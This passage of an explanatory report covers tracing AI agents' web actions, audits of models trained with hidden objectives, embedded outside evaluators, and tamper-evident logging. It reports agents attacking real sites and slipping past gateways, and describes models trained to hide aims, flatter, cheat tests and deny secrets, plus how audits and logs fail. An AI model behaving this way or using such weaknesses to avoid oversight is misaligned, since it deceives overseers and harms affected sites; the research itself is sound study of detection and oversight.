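The developer has the transcript, which includes the task, the commands and usually the server's replies, but may not know whom the agent affected. The transcript may contain only an IP address or the name of a hosting company. One of Anthropic's models attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in an exercise, so a reader could easily have mistaken the attack for part of the exercise. A reader also often cannot tell from a file's text whether its owner meant it to be public.

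| Question | The site's records | The developer's records |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | Usually exact to the second | Sometimes only when the run began and ended |
| What did the visitor do? | The requests that reached this server | The commands, including attempts elsewhere |
| Was the material confidential? | The owner knows | Often unclear |
| Who was responsible? | The last machine that passed the request on | The model, run and task |
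| Why did it happen? | Nothing | The instructions and any written reasoning |

To find out what happened, someone has to match the two sets of records. If Services Australia had noticed a strange request at 4.07 am on 19 June, it would first have had to guess which developer to ask. OpenAI would then have had to search for the portal's address in every transcript from around 18:07 UTC on 18 June. Such searches are expensive. OpenAI's review, which covers about 50 petabytes of data and uses around 7,000 graphics processors, costs more than $500,000 a day.

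### Signed requests and published addresses

Developers can make the matching easier by identifying their agents' requests. OpenAI does this for ChatGPT's browsing agent with a method called Web Bot Auth:

1. OpenAI creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory on its website.
2. When the agent requests a page, OpenAI's software signs parts of the request with the private key. It adds the signature, the name of OpenAI's site, an expiry time and a random number.
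3. The website fetches the public key from the directory, whose location Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* lists, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, someone with OpenAI's private key signed the request, and nobody has altered the signed parts since.

In Willison's example, the signature expired after an hour, and the random number let a site reject a copy of a request it had already received. The signature covered the site's name, the type of request and the path to the page, but not the part of the address after a question mark, which contains an edit's text when a wiki accepts edits through GET. On DseWiki, a signature like this would have proved that OpenAI's agent had visited a page, but not what it had written there.

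Publishing network addresses is simpler. OpenAI does this for GPTBot, the program that collects web pages for training its models. A site owner can compare the addresses in the site's log with the list, and a visitor that calls itself GPTBot but uses an unlisted address is probably an impostor. This requires no new software, but a list of OpenAI's addresses would not have identified the agents that reached DseWiki through Tor.

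The agent should not hold the signing key, because OpenAI's agents have already read stored secrets. The gateway through which traffic leaves the developer's network could add the signature instead. Most websites use encryption, so the gateway would have to decrypt each request, sign it and encrypt it again. That takes extra computing and creates another place where private data can leak.

### From a log entry to the right transcript

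With a signature, the site owner would know which developer to contact, but the developer might have millions of runs to search. A *run identifier* is a code, attached to each request, that the developer can use to find the right transcript. If the agents had sent such codes and DseWiki had logged them, the moderator could have sent one to OpenAI on 2 June, and OpenAI could have looked up the run directly.

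If an agent sent the same code everywhere, websites could compare their logs and follow a user's agent from a clinic to a bank. A developer can avoid this by calculating a different code for each site:

code = F(secret key, run number, site name).

F is a keyed hash function, which scrambles its inputs so that nobody without the secret key can recover the run number or link two codes from the same run. The developer stores each code with its transcript. Websites would still learn that a visitor was using an AI agent, which some users might prefer to keep private. The developer should not give the whole transcript to anyone who sends in a code, since it may contain a customer's files. Instead, the developer can stop the run and disclose only what concerns that site.

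### Notices that people can use

Site owners need somewhere to send these codes, and developers need to know whom to warn. OpenAI sent its warning about a break-in to Services Australia's contact address, where it arrived among routine tips. For a serious incident, a developer should also alert the national cybersecurity agency, as the developers did in India. For a small wiki, the hosting provider may be easier to reach than the owner.

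Eurasia Review's *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article, proposes that a notice list the affected system, the approximate time, the kinds of data or operations involved, the method or credential used, what the developer did to stop the access, and what evidence it has kept. The notice should also separate established facts from uncertain ones. OpenAI's email to Services Australia described the method and what the agent had read, and offered supporting evidence separately. If a developer includes the exact requests and their times from the start, the owner can immediately search the server's log for them and test the flaw. Services Australia took four days after seeing the email to confirm the flaw.

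The owner should still check the logs independently, as Services Australia did, because the agent may have done more than the developer found.

Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. An early warning can give little more than the system's name and the suspected flaw, with details to follow. Some of these warnings will be wrong and waste the recipients' time. A mistaken warning about the Medicare portal would probably have taken a few days to check, but waiting for certainty left the server exposed for weeks.

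Publishing every incident is more controversial. Eurasia Review argues for prompt confidential notices instead, because mandatory publication could expose weaknesses to attackers and discourage developers from reporting mistakes. But an organisation that receives a confidential notice may also want to keep the incident secret. On 18 September, Services Australia's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. If an agent had read personal data, the people affected might have waited even longer to find out.

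OpenAI, which has argued that the industry lacks a standard for disclosing such incidents, is writing a voluntary framework. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure is limited and that American transparency laws would not have covered these events. Australia is considering mandatory reporting, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome it. The EU already sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents.

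### Agents that do not identify themselves

CERT-In describes criminals using freely available agents against Indian companies, and criminals will not sign their agents' requests. An unsigned request could come from a person, a criminal's agent or an agent that has found a way around its developer's gateway. Agents that break rules are the ones site owners most need to identify and the least likely to carry a signature.

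Signatures protect developers from impersonation. If someone opened an account called "OpenAIResearcher" to embarrass OpenAI, the company could point to the missing signature as evidence that the account wasn't its own. But one of its own agents that had got around the gateway would also lack a signature, and the same denial would then be false. A missing signature should therefore never rule out the developer's own agents without a search of the transcripts.

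Signing could also put a developer at a disadvantage. Many site owners would probably block signed agents because they are the easiest to recognise. A developer whose agents then failed at ordinary research would have a reason to send them out unsigned.

Site owners can reduce the damage without knowing who is visiting. CERT-In tells them to remove exposed credentials, shut down forgotten test interfaces and limit what each account can read. Kwon similarly suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible advice for a government agency but a lot to ask of a volunteer who looks after a 25-year-old wiki, and it puts the burden of a developer's mistake on the people affected.

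CERT-In also wants developers to block all outgoing traffic that a test does not need, and to enforce this in the network instead of relying on instructions to the model. Research tasks like those on DseWiki are difficult to restrict this way because they need the web, and a gateway cannot detect which addresses will change a page on an old server. For many of these tests, a developer could give its agents a stored copy of the web. Some answers would be out of date, but the agents could not leave messages on other people's sites or break into their servers.

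## An audit experiment with a hidden objective

Unlike a website's owner, who has only the site's own records, a developer can show an invited auditor almost anything: the model in a chat window, the numbers inside it, its training data, or the office where staff discuss it. Each kind of access requires the developer to give up some secrecy. To find out what auditors gain from this access, researchers have deliberately trained models to have particular faults, then asked people or programs to find them.

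### The diamond in the vault

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, described the underlying difficulty in 2021. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of someone who has a diamond in a vault, a set of cameras, and a model that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model may predict a picture of the diamond because it predicts that the diamond will stay there, or because it predicts that a thief will tamper with the cameras.

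In the second case, the model has worked out something that nobody can see on the screen. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls this *latent knowledge*, and the problem of training a model to report it is known as ELK.

The obvious approach is to ask the model whether the diamond is still there and reward the answers that people accept. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 answers by looking at the cameras, and in ten cases a thief has fooled them.

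| How the model answers | Approved when the cameras are right (990 cases) | Approved when the cameras are wrong (10 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It reports what it knows | 990 | 0 | 990 |
| It predicts what the reviewers believe | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |

Training would favour the model that predicts the reviewers' beliefs, much as the feedback in Lang and colleagues' model favoured clean logs. The owner could instead train only on cases she has checked by opening the vault. Both ways of answering would then earn full reward, so training would not favour either. The blog Astral Codex Ten compares which one the model learns to a coin flip. The owner would not find out which it had learned until it mattered, in a case she couldn't check.

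Telling the model to be honest doesn't solve this, because training still has to connect the word "diamond" with whatever the model uses internally to track the vault. ARC considers this translation between an AI's model of the world and a human's to be the core difficulty. Friedl (2026) later defined the problem formally using causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what in a decision.

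An auditor who questions a model is in the same position as the owner of the vault. If the model denies having a hidden aim, the denial may be true, or it may just be what the auditor is likely to accept. Researchers can measure how well an auditor judges the model only if they already know whether it has one.

### How Anthropic planted the objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) created such a case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They used a weakness of RLHF. The program that scores the answers, called a *reward model*, makes mistakes, and a language model can earn higher scores by exploiting them. They invented 52 such mistakes, for example that reward models overrate recipes containing chocolate, and trained a model to exploit them in three steps:

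1. They trained it on made-up documents that described the invented mistakes and claimed that language models learn to exploit them.
2. They rewarded it for exploiting some of the mistakes. It then also exploited others that it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned the general aim of pleasing reward models and not just a list of habits.
3. They trained it not to reveal this aim under questioning.

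Four teams then had a few days to look for concerning behaviour and explain it. None of them knew the objective or how the model had acquired it. Three teams could examine the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its replies, and did not find the objective.

The winning teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. A sparse autoencoder helps to interpret a model's activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, because the model uses it for many purposes. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite the whole list of activations, a, as a combination of *features*:

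a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed pattern, and the f in front of it measures how strongly that pattern is present. There may be tens of thousands of patterns, but training penalises the autoencoder for using many at once, so nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. A person or a language model then labels each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

Some features are uninformative because they are active in almost all text. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd et al., 2025) discounts them by multiplying each feature's average strength in the passage under study by log(1/d), where d is the share of all text in which the feature is active. A feature with strength 3 that appears in half of all text scores about 2.1, while one with strength 1 that appears in a thousandth of all text scores about 6.9.

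Feature labels and data searches work well together. If a feature about errors in reward models is active while the model writes a recipe, an auditor has a phrase to look for in the training data. In this experiment, such a search could lead to the documents used to plant the objective. But a developer whose model had picked up a bad aim by accident would probably have no documents describing it.

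### How much four teams can show

The result is only weak evidence that auditors need access to internals and training data. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that the team with the least access was the one that failed. That team also lacked both the internals and the data, so the result doesn't show how much each was worth separately.

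All four teams studied the same model, which had one objective that the organisers had chosen and planted. The auditors knew there was something to find, so they had good reason to keep looking after an hour of normal answers. A real auditor has to decide when to stop, and may be examining a model with nothing wrong. The experiment couldn't measure how often a team would report a problem in such a model.

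*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) mentions another exercise, run by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, in which auditors had to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests. Access to the models' inputs and outputs was again not enough. Because people can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, and qualified auditors are scarce, Bricken and colleagues used AI agents instead of human teams to audit Marks and colleagues' model in 2025. *AuditBench* extends the idea to many models.

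### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues gave each of 56 models one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. A bias against AI regulation, for example, comes up when a user discusses a specific law. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. All of them then learned not to confess, half by imitating evasive answers and half with a stronger method that also penalised confessions.

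The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set. It could make ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that has the target continue raw text | 58.0% |
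| A helper model that has the target write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the opening of the target's answer | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Adjustment of the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools don't require access to the target model's internals. They work because the model has learned to hide its behaviour when answering as an assistant, but may not hide it in another role. One hidden behaviour was giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The agent rarely found it by chatting with the target model, and no tool that used the internals helped. But when the target model had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked for Anthropic. The agent followed this up and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

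The helper was essential, since the same three techniques gave 34.5% to 35.0% when the agent had to use them itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it.

Sparse autoencoders added little overall but made a real difference in some cases. On one model with the bias against AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from one to eight out of 16. Another model cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test results into its code. There, the autoencoders revealed features about competitive programming, which the chat did not contain, but the agent lacked the judgment to use this information. It asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. Adjusting the model towards honesty made the audits worse, because the model then often admitted to faults it did not have and the agent pursued them.

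How a model was trained mattered about as much as the tools. Across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. The rate fell to 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Marks and colleagues had also used documents, so their teams may have had a model that was comparatively easy to audit.

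These results do not overturn the 2025 experiment. AuditBench had no tool for searching training data, which the losing team also lacked, and its auditor was a small model, whereas Marks and colleagues used people. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a human auditor who reported ten suspicions, one of them correct, would leave the developer with nine false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues add that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually during normal training.

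### Secrets that a model uses but denies

Cywiński and colleagues reproduced the diamond problem more closely by training models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model knew a secret word and gave hints about it. Another followed coded instructions without revealing what they were. The third gave advice suited to a woman, or to a man in another version, while claiming not to know the user's gender.

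The auditors were smaller models than the ones they examined, just as human overseers may be less capable than future systems. With the last two kinds of model, the auditors guessed the secret more than 90% of the time if they could start the model's answer with words such as "My secret is" or have it write the user's side of the conversation. These methods mostly failed with the models that hid a secret word, because training had suppressed that word. Asking for the word in another language worked better.

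Reading the model's internals helped consistently, but less. When an auditor asks directly for a secret, the model can refuse without using the secret, so the secret may not appear in the activations at that moment. Auditors should therefore read the internals while the model does a task that requires the secret, as well as while they question it. In the vault, they would do this while the model predicts the camera picture.

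These internal methods looked much better in an earlier draft of the study because the models had trained on little except examples related to the secret, which left unusually strong traces of it. When Cywiński and colleagues mixed in at least ten times as many unrelated conversations, the advantage shrank. Other experiments with planted secrets could easily have the same flaw.

### Four kinds of access

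Auditors outside the laboratory have to negotiate for what these experiments simply handed out.

| Access | What it adds | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| An interface to the model | Auditors can test behaviour directly | They may never try the input that triggers a problem |
| The model's internals | They can look for knowledge the model does not express | They may misread a feature or examine the wrong moment |
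| Training data and logs | They can trace a behaviour to its source and check what happened in real use | The developer may supply an incomplete set |
| Presence on site | They can ask staff what exists and request it | Staff may be unable to speak freely, and the developer can end the arrangement |

An ordinary customer can send messages through the interface, but may not be able to write the start of the model's answer or make it continue the user's message. Since those two techniques did so well in both studies, developers should probably give auditors access to them first. Doing so would reveal much less about how a company builds its models than sharing its weights or training data would. The two techniques would not be enough for every audit, as the results for the hardest AuditBench models show.

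In 2025, Cywiński and colleagues wrote that outside auditors generally had only interface access to unreleased models. But that year, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees for its review of Anthropic's pilot risk report. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with the raw chains of thought, for the exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

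Logs matter for a different reason, which is that an experiment on a model can show what it might do, but only records of its use can show what it did. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), thinks it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply outside the test setting. But auditors who receive logs also need to know what is missing from them. METR's investigators discovered how incomplete their first transcripts were only during their six days at OpenAI. Someone who works on site for months has a better chance of learning about records that nobody thought to mention.

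### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman then made a similar promise for OpenAI.

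Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR may question these in public without revealing the redacted content.

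METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic plans two lower tiers. In the lowest, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in that tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier would get more information and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

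The first major result came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't judge the reasoning that depends on it. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might well have reached a different conclusion.

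Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued in September that METR was too small for the task and too close to Anthropic, based partly on METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also objected that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it granted. This last criticism seems the strongest. Choosing different people could reduce the social ties, but Anthropic could still withdraw the authority of better evaluators, whereas a bank cannot tell its supervisor to leave.

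### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four smaller arrangements, set out in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them, and whether OpenAI would detect it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months.
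- METR will carry out two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting models' internals, will analyse models during training. It will publish its findings, but according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, its primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its role closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

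Between them, the assessors will get model checkpoints (saved versions from different points in training), source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on their task. That is far more access than the losing team had in 2025, but less than Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual assessors and choose the employees they speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI itself acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than METR had proposed.

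Sydney Von Arx, whose group traced the agents on the German wiki, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, its staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standard for this work exists yet, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

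The Hugging Face intrusion is a good reason to take the complaint about Slack seriously. The leaders of OpenAI's response did not know that another team had already seen the agents' message board, so evaluators who relied on those leaders to point them to evidence would have missed it too. Internal messages might have led the evaluators to that team.

Apollo's right to publish information also depends on how it learned it. Under the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms keep office rumours out of the report, but they also let OpenAI keep out a true and damaging account that can't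 be proved another way.

### Security, trade secrets and the right to publish

Developers have real reasons for restricting access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing resources or training are commercially sensitive. Giving more people access to a model's weights also creates more opportunities to steal them. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, the companies worry that evaluators could take what they learn to a competitor.

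Much of the secret information is relevant to safety, so it is hard to redact only what is harmless to omit. For instance, how fast AI is accelerating a company's research is directly relevant to the risk, but the methods behind the acceleration are valuable to competitors. Anthropic gave this reason for its redactions in November.

The negotiators have discussed having company employees observe the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. An observer might stop someone from copying files, but would also discourage employees from reporting a problem, so METR has asked for private interviews. Barring individuals from working at two companies makes sense, but barring whole organisations would exclude METR from either Anthropic or OpenAI, and few other organisations have comparable experience. OpenAI's protocols include a secure environment on its premises,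 disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which address the same worry and interfere less with the work.

A developer could search the training data on an auditor's behalf and return only the matching passages. The auditor would choose the queries and could plant a few known documents to check that the searches find them. This would preserve much of what helped the winning teams in 2025 without letting anyone take a copy of the dataset, although an auditor who doesn't yet know what to search for would still need to browse.

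Publication has been harder to settle. Reuters' sources say Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict editorial control on 5 October, weeks after both publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic says this does not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI says it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and receive protection from retaliation.

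The demand for protection may matter most over time. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has a downside, even if nobody tells them so. An evaluator who publishes something embarrassing may not be invited back. METR and Redwood Research admitted to a milder version of this worry after the Hugging Face investigation.

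## Certificate Transparency and logs that reveal alteration

Auditors who receive a developer's logs have to trust that nobody changed them beforehand. Web browsers similarly have to rely on the companies that vouch for websites. After one of those companies failed badly in 2011, engineers built Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs designed so that an operator who alters or removes an entry leaves evidence. The method works for any digital record, and several groups adapted it to AI agents in 2026.

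### How DigiNotar's false certificates went unnoticed

When a browser connects to a bank's website, the server proves its identity with a *certificate*, a file that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. A *certificate authority* should check that the applicant controls the site before signing the certificate. Browsers come with a list of authorities they trust, and in 2011 they accepted a signature from any of them for almost any site. Site owners had no reliable way to find out which certificates the authorities had issued for their sites.

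The security company Fox-IT investigated a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. Its report, *Black Tulip* (2012), dates the break-in to 17 June 2011 and the first false certificate to 10 July. On 19 July, DigiNotar repaired an automatic test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its office records, and the test showed a mismatch. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it found and believed it had contained the problem, but it did not immediately tell its customers or the government. *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists that delay as the first of three major issues.

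DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's sites. Attackers used it for weeks to intercept traffic from about 300,000 network addresses, 95% of them in Iran. Most browsers accepted the certificate because DigiNotar's real key had signed it. Chrome, Google's browser, ran extra checks on Google's own certificates. On 28 August, a Gmail user posted a warning he had received from Chrome, and within a month DigiNotar was bankrupt.

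Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not rule out others, because DigiNotar had kept its logs on the servers the intruder controlled and someone had tampered with them. Investigators would have the same doubt about the log of an AI agent that had administrator rights over the machine storing it.

### Hashes, trees and proofs

Under Certificate Transparency, certificate authorities submit their certificates to public logs run by several organisations. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with signed timestamps from at least two logs. By issuing a timestamp, a log's operator promises to add the certificate to the log. A false certificate for Google must therefore either appear in a public log, where Google can find it, or be rejected by those browsers.

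A log's operator might still want to delete an embarrassing entry. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies the system's second version, describes how to expose such a deletion with a *hash function*. The function H turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, or hash, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same hash, so in practice any change to the data changes the hash.

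The log arranges its hashes in a *Merkle tree*. Here is one with eight entries, e0 to e7:

```
                      root
                  /           \
          h0123                   h4567
         /     \                 /     \
     h01         h23         h45         h67
    /   \       /   \       /   \       /   \
  h0    h1    h2    h3    h4    h5    h6    h7
  |     |     |     |     |     |     |     |
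  e0    e1    e2    e3    e4    e5    e6    e7
```

Each hash in the bottom row comes from one entry, and each hash above it comes from the two below:

h5 = H(0 ‖ e5) and h45 = H(1 ‖ h4 ‖ h5).

The sign ‖ means joining the pieces end to end. The leading 0 or 1 stops anyone from passing off a pair of hashes as an entry. Changing e5 also changes h5, h45, h4567 and the root. The log periodically signs a *tree head*, which contains the root, the number of entries and the time.

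Suppose that a browser maker has the signed tree head and wants to know whether e5 is in the log. The log sends an *inclusion proof* consisting of h4, h67 and h0123, and the browser maker checks it:

1. Compute h5 from e5.
2. Combine h4 with h5 to get h45.
3. Combine h45 with h67 to get h4567.
4. Combine h0123 with h4567 to get a root.
5. Compare this root with the one in the signed tree head. If they match, e5 is in the log.

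The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, or about log₂ n hashes for n entries. For 1,000,000 entries, log₂ n is about 19.9, so 20 hashes are enough, and at 32 bytes each they total 640 bytes. Without the tree, the browser maker would have to download the whole log.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only added entries since an earlier tree head. Suppose a site owner saved the root H(1 ‖ h0123 ‖ h45) when the log had six entries. The log now sends h0123, h45 and h67. The owner computes the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all three. If both match the signed tree heads, the first six entries are unchanged. If the log had deleted e2, no value of h0123 could produce both roots. For a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 hashes.

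### Why monitors must compare tree heads

A dishonest log operator could maintain two trees, showing Google one without the false certificate and everyone else one with it. Each tree would grow consistently, so every proof would pass verification for anyone who saw only one tree.

*Monitors*, programs that follow the logs and look for suspicious certificates, can expose the deception by comparing tree heads. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots prove that the log has misbehaved. If the numbers of entries differ, the monitors can request a proof that the two heads are consistent, which a log with conflicting trees could not supply.

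An earlier draft, reproduced in *TRANS (Public Notary Transparency)*, claimed that Merkle trees removed the need to trust logs blindly. The final specification instead treats each log as a trusted third party, because it does not specify how monitors should compare tree heads. *NovaFabric* (2026), a proposal for recording agent runs, fills this gap by requiring independent *witnesses* to sign each tree head before anyone accepts it. A log's operator would then have to deceive the witnesses or get their help to show two trees.

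### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for the internet address 1.1.1.1 without its owner's permission. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses this address for a service that looks up the network addresses of websites. Fina said that it had been testing its own systems and that someone had entered the wrong address. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports no evidence that anyone misused the certificates.

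All twelve certificates were in the public logs, but Cloudflare did not notice them for more than 18 months, even though it runs logs itself and alerts customers to suspicious certificates. Its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. Its staff also could not keep up with the number of certificates issued for its many domains, and it had not turned on alerts for all of them because the alerts were so noisy.

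A post on the forum Hacker News drew attention to the certificates on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff then misjudged two reports sent directly to the company. The right team reacted only to *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025), a mailing-list message of 3 September that listed several of the certificates.

Once Cloudflare knew where to look, it had a list of nine certificates within 15 minutes of declaring an incident, whereas DigiNotar's investigators still had an incomplete list after a year. But Cloudflare was lucky that Fina had logged the certificates, because most programs that use Cloudflare's lookup service do not require certificates to be in a log.

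### Building such a log for agents

A company can apply the same method to an agent's actions:

1. A network gateway or the operating system records each action. The agent cannot write to this record.
2. The recorder hashes the entry and adds it to a Merkle tree.
3. Every minute or every hundred actions, the recorder sends a signed tree head to a separate party, such as a customer or an auditor.
4. After an incident, investigators check the entries they receive against the saved tree heads.

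The choice of recorder matters because the agent in the backup example maintained the company's gateway and could have interfered with the gateway's log. The cloud provider's network log would be a better choice, provided the agent had no rights over it. *Right to History* (2026) puts the recorder in the operating system.

An agent's model usually takes far longer to choose an action than a logging system takes to record it. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a system that records what the agent proposed, which rules applied, who approved the action, what ran and what changed. A typical event took about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, compared with 20 microseconds and 272 bytes for ordinary logging. *AuditWeave* (2026) reports that protecting the log made recording take 93 times as long, but one processor core could still handle about 44,600 events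 per second. For device logs, *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) reports more than 130,000 entries per second with under 5 MB of memory. Most of these results come from synthetic workloads or benchmarks.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their tree heads on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party controls. They estimate that publishing one head per 100 events would cost $2.30 for 100,000 events on a low-cost network and $6,885 on Ethereum's main network. An intruder who takes over the recorder can still rewrite any entries that no published head covers. At one event per second, publishing a head every 100 events leaves the last 100 seconds exposed. Publishing one every ten events would reduce this to ten seconds and raise the cost on the low-cost network to about $23.

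In tests, a plain *hash chain*, in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one, missed changes to the last entry because no later entry contained its hash. A Merkle tree detected those changes, but only outside copies of the tree heads revealed a complete second version of the log. A company that keeps both its log and its tree heads therefore gives outsiders little protection against the company.

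The outside copy does not have to be on a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain makes sense when the parties to a possible dispute have not agreed in advance on who will hold the tree heads. If a company and its auditor can agree on a timestamping service, using it is simpler and may well be cheaper.

The recorder also needs to store an entry safely before the action goes ahead, or a crash could erase the only evidence of it. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) studies when a recorder may confirm that it has saved a decision about an agent's action. The paper does not claim that its cryptography is new, and it notes that logging alone does not satisfy a duty of human oversight.

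### What an intact log can leave out

The tree shows whether anyone has changed or removed an entry since the last tree head held by an outside party. It does not show that the recorder entered every event or that the entries were true to begin with. The entries may also go unread, as with the Fina certificates. Sealing OpenAI's July transcripts would therefore not have settled the doubts about them.

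Dai, Yang and colleagues tested this in *Hearsay* (2026) with a *harness*, the program that carries out a model's tool calls and normally writes the transcript. They added a hash chain to the harness of aider, a coding agent, and then made the harness write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never wrote in another 14. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

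Records can also lose information without anyone meaning to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends several at once, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with one model, the harness rejected replies for this or a similar reason, yet the transcripts looked complete. None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the framework.

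Stronger signatures would not reveal an action that was left out of the log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this with two possible histories. In one, an agent sends two approved emails and logs both. In the other, it also sends a third email without approval and doesn't log it. The log and its signatures are identical in both cases, so someone who has only the log cannot tell which history occurred and cannot establish that a person approved every email.

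Certificate Transparency handles omission mainly through browsers, which refuse certificates that lack a log's timestamp. A company could copy this by having its mail gateway refuse any agent's message that lacks proof that the log has accepted it. This would cover email, but an agent that found another route to the internet could still send data out unrecorded.

### Comparing two records

The remaining way to find omissions is to compare the log with another record that the agent and its harness do not control. The investigators at OpenAI did this when they matched messages on the agents' board to transcripts. For the copied customer table, the company could compare the transcript with the cloud provider's network log:

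| Transfer in the transcript? | Transfer in the network log? | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
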